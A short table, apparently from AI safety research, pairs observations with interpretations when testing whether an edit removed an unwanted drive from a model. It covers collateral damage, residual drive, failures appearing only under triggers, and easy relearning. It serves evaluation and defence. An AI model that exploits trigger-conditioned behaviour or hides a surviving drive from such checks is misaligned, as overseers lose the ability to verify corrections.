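| Random edits reduce the drive just as much | General disruption could explain the effect |
| The drive falls along with unrelated abilities | The edit may have damaged the model generally |
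| Only the targeted edit reduces the drive, and some remains | The target contributes to the drive, but the drive is not gone |
| No failures in n independent trials | The failure rate is probably below about 3/n on similar prompts |
| Failures appear only under triggers or late in answers | The edit suppresses the drive in some conditions |
| The drive returns more easily than in a model that never had it | Some of the drive probably survived |
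| The model passes every check | The claim of removal is credible within the range of the tests |
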